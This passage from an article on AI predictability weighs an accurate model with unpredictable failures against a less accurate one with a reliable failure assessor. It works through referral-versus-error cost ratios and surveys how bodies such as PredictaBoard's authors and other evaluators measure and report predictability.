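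Rabanser and colleagues address a similar objection, that separate measures of reliability will become redundant once models are capable enough. They argue that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ, since one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different ones on each run. But the objection also applies when a model's error rate is merely below the operator's tolerance. Their reply is therefore strongest for strict tolerances. Few systems make mistakes on less than one input in a thousand, so an operator who needs that error rate will usually have to reject some inputs.

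The limit b/(1 − t) can show when an assessor isn't worth building. At a tolerance of 10%, a system that succeeds on half of all inputs can have a region of at most 56%, so there is no point in building an assessor for it if the more accurate system already has a region of 60%.

### Who does the rejected work

The region doesn't reflect what happens to rejected inputs. Someone still has to deal with them, so a system that rejects half its inputs may need a large staff. Pacchiardi and colleagues left costs out of PredictaBoard because they differ between applications. An operator who knows their own costs can work out which system is cheaper.

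Let an error cost E and a referral to a person cost R. Suppose that A succeeds on a share a of inputs and its failures are completely unpredictable, while B succeeds on a smaller share b and has a perfect assessor. Accepting everything from A costs (1 − a)E per input. Using B costs (1 − b)R, because the operator refers every input that B would fail. B is cheaper when

E/R > (1 − b)/(1 − a)

With the accuracies in PredictaBoard's example, 66% and 50%, the ratio is 0.5/0.34, or about 1.5. B would be the better choice whenever an error costs more than one and a half times as much as a referral. As A gets more accurate, the ratio rises quickly:

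| Accuracy of A (unpredictable failures) | B is 50% accurate | B is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 2 |
| 95% | 10 | 4 |
| 99% | 50 | 20 |

These figures overstate B's advantage, because no real assessor is perfect and A's failures will usually be partly predictable. For real systems, the operator can compare the extra referrals with the errors avoided. Suppose that A accepts 90% of inputs and fails on 10% of those, while B accepts 60% and fails on 2%. For every 1,000 inputs, A makes 90 errors and B makes 12, but B needs 300 more referrals. That is almost four extra referrals for each error avoided, so B is the better choice only if an error is at least about four times as bad as a referral. Before comparing the systems, the operator should set each one's threshold according to how bad an error is relative to a referral.

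The harm from each referral may also grow with the number of referrals. If a company's staff can handle 1,000 queries a day and B rejects 5,000, most of those customers will have to wait. In a car, handing control to an inattentive driver at high speed could be as dangerous as the error it is meant to prevent.

Some operators can avoid the choice by using both systems. If B handles the half of the inputs on which it predictably succeeds, and A handles the rest with its usual 66% accuracy, the combined error rate would be 17%, half of A's rate alone. In practice it would be higher, because questions that B fails tend to be hard for A too.

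The less accurate system is therefore most likely to be the better choice when an error is many times worse than a referral, people have time to handle the rejected inputs, the accuracy gap is modest, and the assessor has proved reliable on the operator's own inputs.

### Who reports predictability

Official bodies have named predictability as a goal for AI. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the European Union's expert group on AI, which lists predictability among the beliefs that make up trust in AI, and a 2022 international standard that treats it as an essential property. The passages they cite don't give a way to measure it.

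Evaluators have made more progress. Rabanser and colleagues keep a public dashboard of their results and suggest that organisations set minimum levels of reliability before they let an agent work unsupervised, as aviation authorities do for aircraft. They note that standard benchmarks don't measure whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. The September 2026 review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists predictability among the qualities to measure, but defines it as whether a system is correct when it is confident.

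Other evaluators check whether a system performs consistently across repeated runs. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of 12 language models as tools for medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several models that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another, a difference that would not appear in a single benchmark score. Repeated runs are useful when building an assessor, but they don't show which inputs a system will fail on.

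The predictably valid region is closer to what an operator needs than average accuracy is, but PredictaBoard's published results cover only models from 2024 and earlier. Some developers may measure the region for their own products, but benchmark reports don't usually include it, so a buyer who wants it for a current model will probably have to measure it themselves.
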